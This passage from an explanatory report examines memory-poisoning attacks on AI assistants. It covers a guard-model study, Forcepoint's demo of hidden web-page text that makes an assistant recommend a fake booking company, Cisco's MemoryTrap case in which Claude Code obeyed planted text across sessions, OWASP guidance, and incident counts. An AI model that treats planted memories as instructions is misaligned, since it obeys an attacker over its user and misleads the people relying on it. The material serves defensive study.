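Limiting the influence of stored memories may work better than trying to detect bad ones. *Membrane* (2026) tested a store of safety lessons that a guard model consults before it allows or blocks a request. When a fifth of the new entries were poisoned, the guard retrieved them 2.3 to 7.5 per cent of the time, and successful attacks rose from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent. False alarms rose more, from 10.8 to 15.4 per cent. Even an attacker who wrote entries directly into the store couldn't push successful attacks above 2.5 per cent. The paper attributes this to the guard treating retrieved entries as background information rather than instructions.

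### Demonstrations by security companies

Faizan describes a scenario with a similar risk in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, written for the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, where hidden text near the bottom names a fake company as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the fake company.

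The demonstration is a short Python program with no language model or embeddings. It saves text that matches fixed phrases and retrieves a memory if either the memory or the question contains a word such as "travel" or "provider". It therefore retrieves any memory that mentions a provider, whatever the question. The "vulnerable agent" then prints the memory as advice. The program illustrates the idea, but it couldn't have failed, so it isn't evidence about real assistants. Faizan calls it a concept and "not a full-fledged attack scenario", although Forcepoint promotes the same work under the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory".

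The proposed defence scores each memory for risk, adding points for signs such as a claim of authority or a new web address. In the program, a memory that the user hasn't confirmed starts with 25 points, any word on a set list adds 25, and the program blocks memories that reach 50. It would block an unconfirmed note that the user prefers to contact airlines by phone, because "contact" is on the list. The post gives no error rates for the method.

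TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* claims more than Forcepoint's post shows. It says that researchers have already demonstrated the technique on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and it attributes MINJA's success rates to the models that Sunil and colleagues tested.

MemoryTrap is a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In a Help Net Security interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler says that the attacker's text reached both the saved memory and other instructions that the assistant trusts, where it could influence later sessions. He says the flaw has been fixed. The assistant's failure was to obey planted text as if it were its own instructions. Habler doesn't explain in the interview how Claude Code retrieves memories, so it is unknown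 whether embeddings played a role.

### What OWASP tells operators

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives operators advice on this part of a system. OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks. The entry names five:

- people gaining access to embeddings or documents without permission
- leaks between groups that share a vector store, and conflicts between sources
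- inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a text from its embedding
- poisoned data
- unwanted changes in the model's behaviour, such as a less sympathetic tone

The first three mainly concern secrecy. Only the fourth covers text planted to change answers, and its example is a CV with hidden instructions to recommend the candidate. That is mostly prompt injection, because a search about the candidate would return the CV even without the hidden instructions.

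OWASP recommends that operators control which users can access which parts of the store, accept data only from verified sources and check it for hidden text, review and label data when they combine collections, and keep unalterable logs of retrievals.

EchoLeak shows the limits of the first two measures. The employee was allowed to read both the attacker's email and the confidential files, so access rights did not require Copilot to keep them apart. An assistant that searches a mailbox can't use only verified sources without ignoring much of the mail. The entry doesn't advise operators to test whether their retriever ranks the right passages first, so it does little to address the ordinary errors that encoders make with negation or long documents.

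OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry on vectors and embeddings fell from eighth place to ninth and kept its scope. The prompt injection entry, still ranked first, now covers instructions that persist in memory. A separate OWASP list covers agents that carry memory between sessions.

The new edition also has an appendix mapping each risk to other frameworks, including NIST's AI guidance and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS lists memory poisoning as AML.T0080, the entry Microsoft used to classify the "Summarize with AI" links.

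### How common the attacks are

For the 2026 edition, OWASP also analysed 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote among practitioners still counts for three-quarters of the ranking. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but on the incident data alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. Invicti, which sells security software, reports that OWASP attributes the low number of recorded incidents to good defences.

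A better explanation may be that the databases mostly record flaws in particular products that somebody found and reported. A false passage on a company's wiki can distort answers without any such flaw, so it may never be recorded, whether or not the defences work. Invicti's summary gives no separate count for vector and embedding weaknesses.

Microsoft's 50 prompts are a more direct count of attempts to plant text, but they can't be turned into a rate because Microsoft doesn't say how many links it examined, how many people clicked, or how many memories changed. All the prompts contained phrases such as "remember" or "trusted source". The searches Microsoft recommends to customers look for the same words, so they would miss instructions phrased differently, and the original count may have missed some too. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since those searches run in its Defender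 security products.

Incident databases can add errors. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a record in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, gives the number of companies as over 50, but Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated. Anyone who counted cases from such records would repeat their errors.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning broadly and that mainly security researchers demonstrate it. This fits Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals, because the prompts Microsoft found came from businesses promoting themselves. His view deserves some weight, since security companies gain more from describing a threat as urgent than from playing it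 down. But it is one expert's impression and covers only attacks that somebody noticed.

A successful attack of this kind is easy to miss. Someone who clicked a summary button weeks ago has no reason to connect it with a recommendation today, and a biased recommendation looks much like an unbiased one. The retrieval logs that OWASP recommends would let an operator trace a suspicious answer to the email, passage or memory behind it. The operator could also use them to count how often planted text reached the generator, which outsiders can't do for a closed system.
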